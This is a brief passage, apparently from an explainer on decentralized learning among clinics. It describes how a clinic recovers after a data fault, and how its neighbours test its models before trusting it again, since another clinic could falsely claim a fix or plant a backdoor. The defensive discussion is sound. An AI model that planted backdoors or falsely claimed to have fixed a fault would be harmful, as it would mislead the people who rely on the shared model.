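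Clinic 3 can then restart from a neighbour's model and train on the corrected data. Its neighbours should test its new models for several rounds before restoring its full weight, since clinic 7 could also claim to have found and fixed a fault. The neighbours would have to search for backdoors as well as measure the loss.
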